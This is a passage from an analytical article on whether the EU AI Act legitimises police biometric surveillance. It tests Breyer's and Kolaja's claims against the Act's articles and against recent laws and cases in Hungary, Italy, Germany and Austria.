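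Vogiatzoglou doubts that governments will use the exclusion much, since suppliers would have to build separate products for the police and the intelligence services. That seems too optimistic, because an intelligence service can buy the system made for the police, with the documentation and testing that the Act requires of the manufacturer, and use it without following the Act's conditions on use.

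### Behaviour, race and lie detection

Breyer also listed behavioural monitoring in the European Pirates' statement on the day of the final vote, and he was right to include it, because Article 5 does not ban it in public places. The software need not identify anyone, so the rules on remote biometric identification do not cover it either. If the software infers people's intentions from features such as their gait, it may count as emotion recognition, which the Act treats as high-risk.

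Breyer overstated what the law allows in *Inside the EU's Orwellian Agenda*, an interview The European Conservative published before the June 2024 elections. He said that France had legalised AI that alerts the police as soon as someone behaves differently from the crowd, and that this would be "totally legal in Europe". France had needed a special law for the Paris Olympics. That law allowed software to detect predefined events, such as abandoned luggage or a surge in a crowd, and prohibited facial recognition. The AI Act does not prevent other countries from allowing the practice, but that alone does not make it lawful, because they would also have to comply with data protection law and their own constitutions.

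His charge of "racial classification" depends on an exemption in Article 5(1)(g). The provision bans systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, sexual orientation or sex life, by what they believe in religion, philosophy or politics, or by whether they belong to a trade union. But it exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

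On a narrow reading, the exemption covers only the sorting of files. The Act's recitals give the example of arranging images by hair or eye colour, as the police might do when a witness has described a robber. On a broad reading, the last few words are a separate exemption that frees the police from the ban altogether. Reclaim Your Face read it broadly enough to conclude that the police could sort people in CCTV footage by skin colour, though it found this hard to reconcile with EU law against discrimination.

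Some governments wanted the police to be able to do more than sort files. According to Investigate Europe, France wrote to the Council in November 2023 that the police must remain able to use signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk. The Council's list allowed the police to categorise people by race or religion only where the trait had a direct link with a specific crime or threat. The exemption in the final Act has no such condition, although it refers to data rather than people. Breyer was therefore right that Parliament's ban, which had no exception for the police, was weakened, but wrong to present racial classification as simply permitted. Private companies may not do it, and the courts will have to decide how far the police may go.

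Breyer's wording fits the law best on the "video lie detector", software that claims to detect deception from a person's face. Article 5 as enacted bans AI that infers emotions only in workplaces and educational institutions, and even there allows it for medical or safety reasons. Parliament had wanted the ban to cover the police and border guards as well. But according to Investigate Europe, Denmark argued in November 2023 that any ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions.

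In *AI Act deal*, Müller and Spielkamp objected on behalf of AlgorithmWatch that authorities could still use emotion recognition on asylum seekers, who are less able to avoid it than employees, who can at least look for another job. Breyer called the technology unscientific, and the Act's recitals also express serious concerns about its scientific basis. The lawmakers nevertheless classed lie detectors for the police and border authorities as high-risk systems. Suppliers will have to document and test them, but only from December 2027, when the rules on recorded footage also begin to apply.

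## Does the law legitimise surveillance? The legal dispute and national practice

When Breyer said that Parliament was "legitimising" biometric mass surveillance, he may have meant that the Act gives the police a new legal power. He may also have meant that it makes the practice respectable, since a government that scans faces can now cite an EU law that provides for it. His phrase "instruction manual" suggests a third meaning, that the Act gives ministries a template from which they can copy the purposes and safeguards a surveillance law needs.

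Breyer's colleague Marcel Kolaja made the boldest legal claim, saying in the European Pirates' statement on the day of the final vote that the Act should have banned an Orwellian tool, "but instead it explicitly legalises it". Two months earlier, Breyer had been more careful and warned of mass surveillance only where governments "decide to steer this course".

### A law that needs another law

Kolaja was wrong about live identification, because the police may not use it without a national law. Under Article 5(5), that law must specify the objectives and crimes for which they may use it, and how they obtain and report authorisations. The same paragraph lets member states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification in general, so a government could ban it altogether. According to the recitals, the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis that the police need under data protection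 law.

That requirement comes from Directive 2016/680, which governs how the police handle personal data. As a rule, they may use biometric data to identify people only if a law authorises it, it is strictly necessary and there are safeguards. Before the AI Act, a country could allow live identification by passing a law that met this test. The Act added a closed list of purposes and crimes, and a general rule that a judge must approve each search, neither of which was in the directive. A government could once have argued that scanning a shopping street for thieves was strictly necessary, but the Act now forbids such scanning.

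For retrospective identification, too, the Act's conditions apply in addition to those of older data protection law, as the German parliament's research service explains in *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), citing a legal commentary by Eisenberger and Binder. Police who satisfy Article 26(10) must still show separately that data protection law allows the search.

Breyer's word "legitimising" is easier to defend than Kolaja's "legalises". Before the Act, it was unclear whether scanning a whole crowd could ever be strictly necessary, and the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban in 2021. The EU now considers such scanning acceptable for three objectives. The European Court of Justice can still find a search disproportionate, because fundamental rights rank above the Act, but national judges may be more reluctant to reject a purpose the EU's lawmakers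 have approved.

*Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger et al., 2026), a motion by the German party Die Linke, argues that the Act creates the conditions for more mass surveillance. But it also relies on Articles 5(5) and 26(10) to ask the German government for a national ban on both live and retrospective identification in public. The motion agrees with Austria's government, which objected on record when the Act was adopted that rules on when the state may watch people do not belong in a law regulating a market.

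### Hungary and Italy

In March 2024 Breyer named Hungary as an illiberal government that the Act would not restrain. A year later Hungary adopted amendments that would permit live identification of protesters, according to EDRi's *One year of the AI Act*. The amendments accompanied a ban on assemblies such as the Budapest Pride march, and extended an existing facial recognition law to petty offences, including attending a banned assembly. The march went ahead in June 2025, and the police later said they would not take action against participants. It is unclear whether the amendments still applied in late 2026.

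The Act did not enable this. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and is punishable only by a fine, so the police may not scan a crowd live to find the participants. The Hungarian authorities could reply that they photograph the crowd first and compare the faces later. The ban on live scanning would not cover that, and the conditions in Article 26(10) do not apply yet. EDRi cites the amendments as an example of poor implementation and enforcement of the Act.

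Breyer was therefore right to cite Hungary, but Hungary did not need the Act as an instruction manual. If it had followed the Act's exceptions, its law would have been much narrower.

In Italy, the lower house of parliament stopped a vote on new rules for facial recognition and video surveillance on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). Yet about a week later, Silini's *Fedpol setzt ab 2027 auf Gesichtserkennung* (2026), on the Swiss news site Watson, reported that Italy had recently allowed the technology. The vote may have resumed in the meantime, or the Swiss article may have described the plans as settled too early. The Act requires Italy to pass a national law before its police can use live identification, but it did not determine what the Italian government asked for.

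The Swiss article reports that the country's federal police plan to introduce facial recognition from 2027, although Switzerland is outside the EU and not bound by the AI Act. Police forces want this technology whether or not the EU has regulated it.

### German stations and streets

The German parliament has come closest to doing what Breyer predicted. On 10 July 2026 it voted to let the Federal Police, who guard railway stations, borders and airports, use live facial recognition in special situations of danger, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported. The interior committee had added this power to the government's bill, according to the Bundestag document with its recommendations.

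Because of a mishap in the July vote, members had to vote again on 25 September, this time by roll call and without a debate, as Hausding announced on the parliament's website in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The law then received the required absolute majority (ntv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, also approved it (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

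The AI Act left room for such a law, which the Federal Police have needed since February 2025 to use live identification lawfully. But however German politicians interpret "special danger", the police may use live identification only for the Act's three objectives and need independent approval each time.

A proposal to give the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) the same power against international terrorism is better evidence for the "instruction manual" claim. The proposal cites the Act's second exception by paragraph number, and its explanation copies the phrase about a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life almost word for word. But any such law has to stay within the Act, so the copying does not prove that the Act gave the drafters the idea. The German police had already tested live facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017, before the Act existed.

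The states did not wait for the federal law either. In summer 2025 the police in Hesse introduced live recognition around Frankfurt's main station. This was the first regular use in Germany, and Vogtschmidt and colleagues call it a "Dammbruch" (a breach in the dam). In August 2026 Baden-Württemberg's interior minister, Manuel Hagel, called for remote biometric identification against terrorism. The state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, warned that errors would have serious consequences, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Datenschützer warnt vor biometrischer Echtzeit-Erkennung* (2026). The Act's ban and conditions apply to both states, but there is no sign that the Act prompted either move.

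Cameras that detect behaviour raise a different legal question. Until mid-2025 only Mannheim used automated video surveillance in public, according to *Einer Demokratie unwürdig*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org (Schwarzbeck, 2026). Frankfurt then adopted it, Hamburg followed about two months later, and in July 2026 Berlin and two cities in Baden-Württemberg were preparing systems. The new federal law also allows automated detection of dangers at stations, in a separate section from facial recognition. The AI Act had almost no role in these developments, because it leaves such software in public places to German police law and the constitution.

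According to Schwarzbeck, the stations and Baden-Württemberg are to get both technologies together. If a camera flags a man for pacing on a platform and a second program immediately compares his face with a watchlist, the comparison is live identification. The police would need to be pursuing one of the three objectives and have an authorisation, but pacing is neither a crime nor a specific threat. The Act would therefore ordinarily prohibit the combination, although it permits the first step.

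In July 2026, the interior ministry also published a bill that would give the domestic intelligence service access to surveillance cameras. The Act's national security exclusion could cover such use.

### Searching the internet for a face

When the BKA searches the police's own photographs, it can recognise only people already in its files. The German government wants to let the BKA and the Federal Police also compare faces with publicly accessible pictures on the internet, and to let the migration office identify asylum seekers in this way. According to the bill in the Bundestag, the police need such comparisons to identify and locate people. The previous government tried to introduce a similar power in 2024 but failed in the Bundesrat.

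The obstacle for the 2025 drafts is Article 5(1)(e), which bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. The drafts expressly excluded real-time comparisons, so they do not involve live identification.

A technical report commissioned by AlgorithmWatch concluded that the police could not search without such a database. Without one, a program would have to visit websites, download pictures, measure the faces and compare them afresh for every search, which would take months or years. A usable search engine does this work beforehand and stores the measurements in an index, which is a database. The parliament's research service asked three more experts, and all of them agreed.

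The technical report concluded that the planned searches would break EU law. The research service considered this too sweeping, because the ban covers only databases that an AI system builds through untargeted collection. A program without AI can download pictures, and the police could build a new database of a defined group for each investigation, though the service doubted that this would be practical.

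The argument about ordinary programs helps the government less than it seems to. Downloading pictures may not require AI, but modern software for measuring faces generally does, and photographs do not form a facial recognition database until the faces in them have been measured. The research service points to older methods that work without AI, but the police would then be limited to what those methods can achieve.

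Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue in AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* that the proposed police powers violate EU law and the German constitution. They ask the government to withdraw the bills.

At a parliamentary hearing in September 2026, BKA vice-president Martina Link said that the Act forbids the authorities to collect and store the pictures themselves. She saw an advantage in the bill because it would let the authorities use outside providers such as PimEyes, a commercial face search engine. Köver (2026) objected in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that these companies break the same ban, so the police would be relying on the companies' violation.

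PimEyes has faced few consequences for the violation. Three weeks after the hearing, Köver (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that the search engine was still operating and that the Bundesnetzagentur, the responsible authority, was saying little about it.

This case counts against Breyer's description of the Act as an instruction manual, because the government wanted the power before the ban applied and the Act is an obstacle to getting it. But if the police may buy results from a company that ignores the ban, they will get much the same search as they would without the ban.

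### Police photographs and the Digital Omnibus

The BKA has compared faces with its own photographs since 2008, sixteen years before the Act. According to *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026), the police database held 7.6 million pictures of about 5.4 million people in January 2026. Federal and state police ran about 313,500 searches in 2025, up from 121,000 in 2024.

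The Act is unlikely to have caused this large increase, because its rules on these searches had not yet begun to apply. The BKA switched to AI-based software in September 2024, which is said to have reduced the error rate to below one per cent, and better results give detectives a reason to search more often.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The delay covers Article 26(10) because that provision is in the section of the Act on the duties of suppliers and users of high-risk systems.

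The reason for the delay does not fit this rule very well, because a court does not need technical standards to decide whether the police may search for a suspect's face, even if manufacturers may need them to know how to test their software. Lawmakers could have let Article 26(10) start on time and postponed the rest. The rule may not apply to the BKA's existing software until 2030.

Vogtschmidt and colleagues had wanted Germany to use the Omnibus talks to push for an EU-wide moratorium on biometric recognition in public places. Instead, the talks delayed the safeguards that Parliament had managed to keep.

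Five pro-Palestinian activists are on trial in Stuttgart, accused of breaking into a site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems in Ulm. A state police officer testified that he had examined pictures of a registered demonstration to see whether the defendants had come to the police's attention before. He identified two of the defendants and four other people who have no known connection with the case. According to Rochel, their names, addresses and dates of birth are in the file. The officer said he had followed a "principle of completeness".

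David Werdermann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, told Rochel that no such principle exists and that the searches were unlawful. The state police declined to comment on the proceedings. Article 26(10) would probably have forbidden the additional searches, because the exemption for identifying a potential suspect does not cover people who are not under suspicion. For now, the four have to rely on German law and data protection law.

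In Austria, those older rules were enough for a ruling against the police. Officers photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and compared his face with a database of more than 600,000 others. They opened a criminal investigation, later dropped it, and never told him about the search, which he discovered only by asking for his data. The data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed his complaint.

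The Austrian police had relied on a general provision for comparing identification data, which lawmakers originally wrote for fingerprints. The directive on police data requires national law to state the purposes and kinds of data clearly, and internal police instructions cannot replace safeguards in the law. The authority was deciding a single complaint, but in epicenter.works' reading, every search since 2020 that relied only on this provision lacked a valid basis.

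The AI Act played no part in the Austrian case. The ruling shows that the law already restricted the police before the Act, which weakens the claim that the Act was the first real restriction on them. But it also shows that Article 26(10) does not legalise such searches, because the Austrian police could meet all its conditions and still lack a legal basis. If Austria wants to continue the searches, its parliament will have to pass a clearer law, and could use Article 26(10) as a model.

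### Breyer since July 2024

Breyer is not known to have commented on the Commission's guidelines, the Hungarian amendments, the German bills or the Omnibus, although he may have mentioned them in his Mastodon posts.

Breyer's known posts from 2026 concern "chat control", the campaigners' name for EU plans to have private messages scanned for child abuse material. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (30 September 2026), he reported that the latest trilogue had ended without the "dirty deal" to permanently legalise mass scanning. He credited public pressure and Parliament's firm stance.
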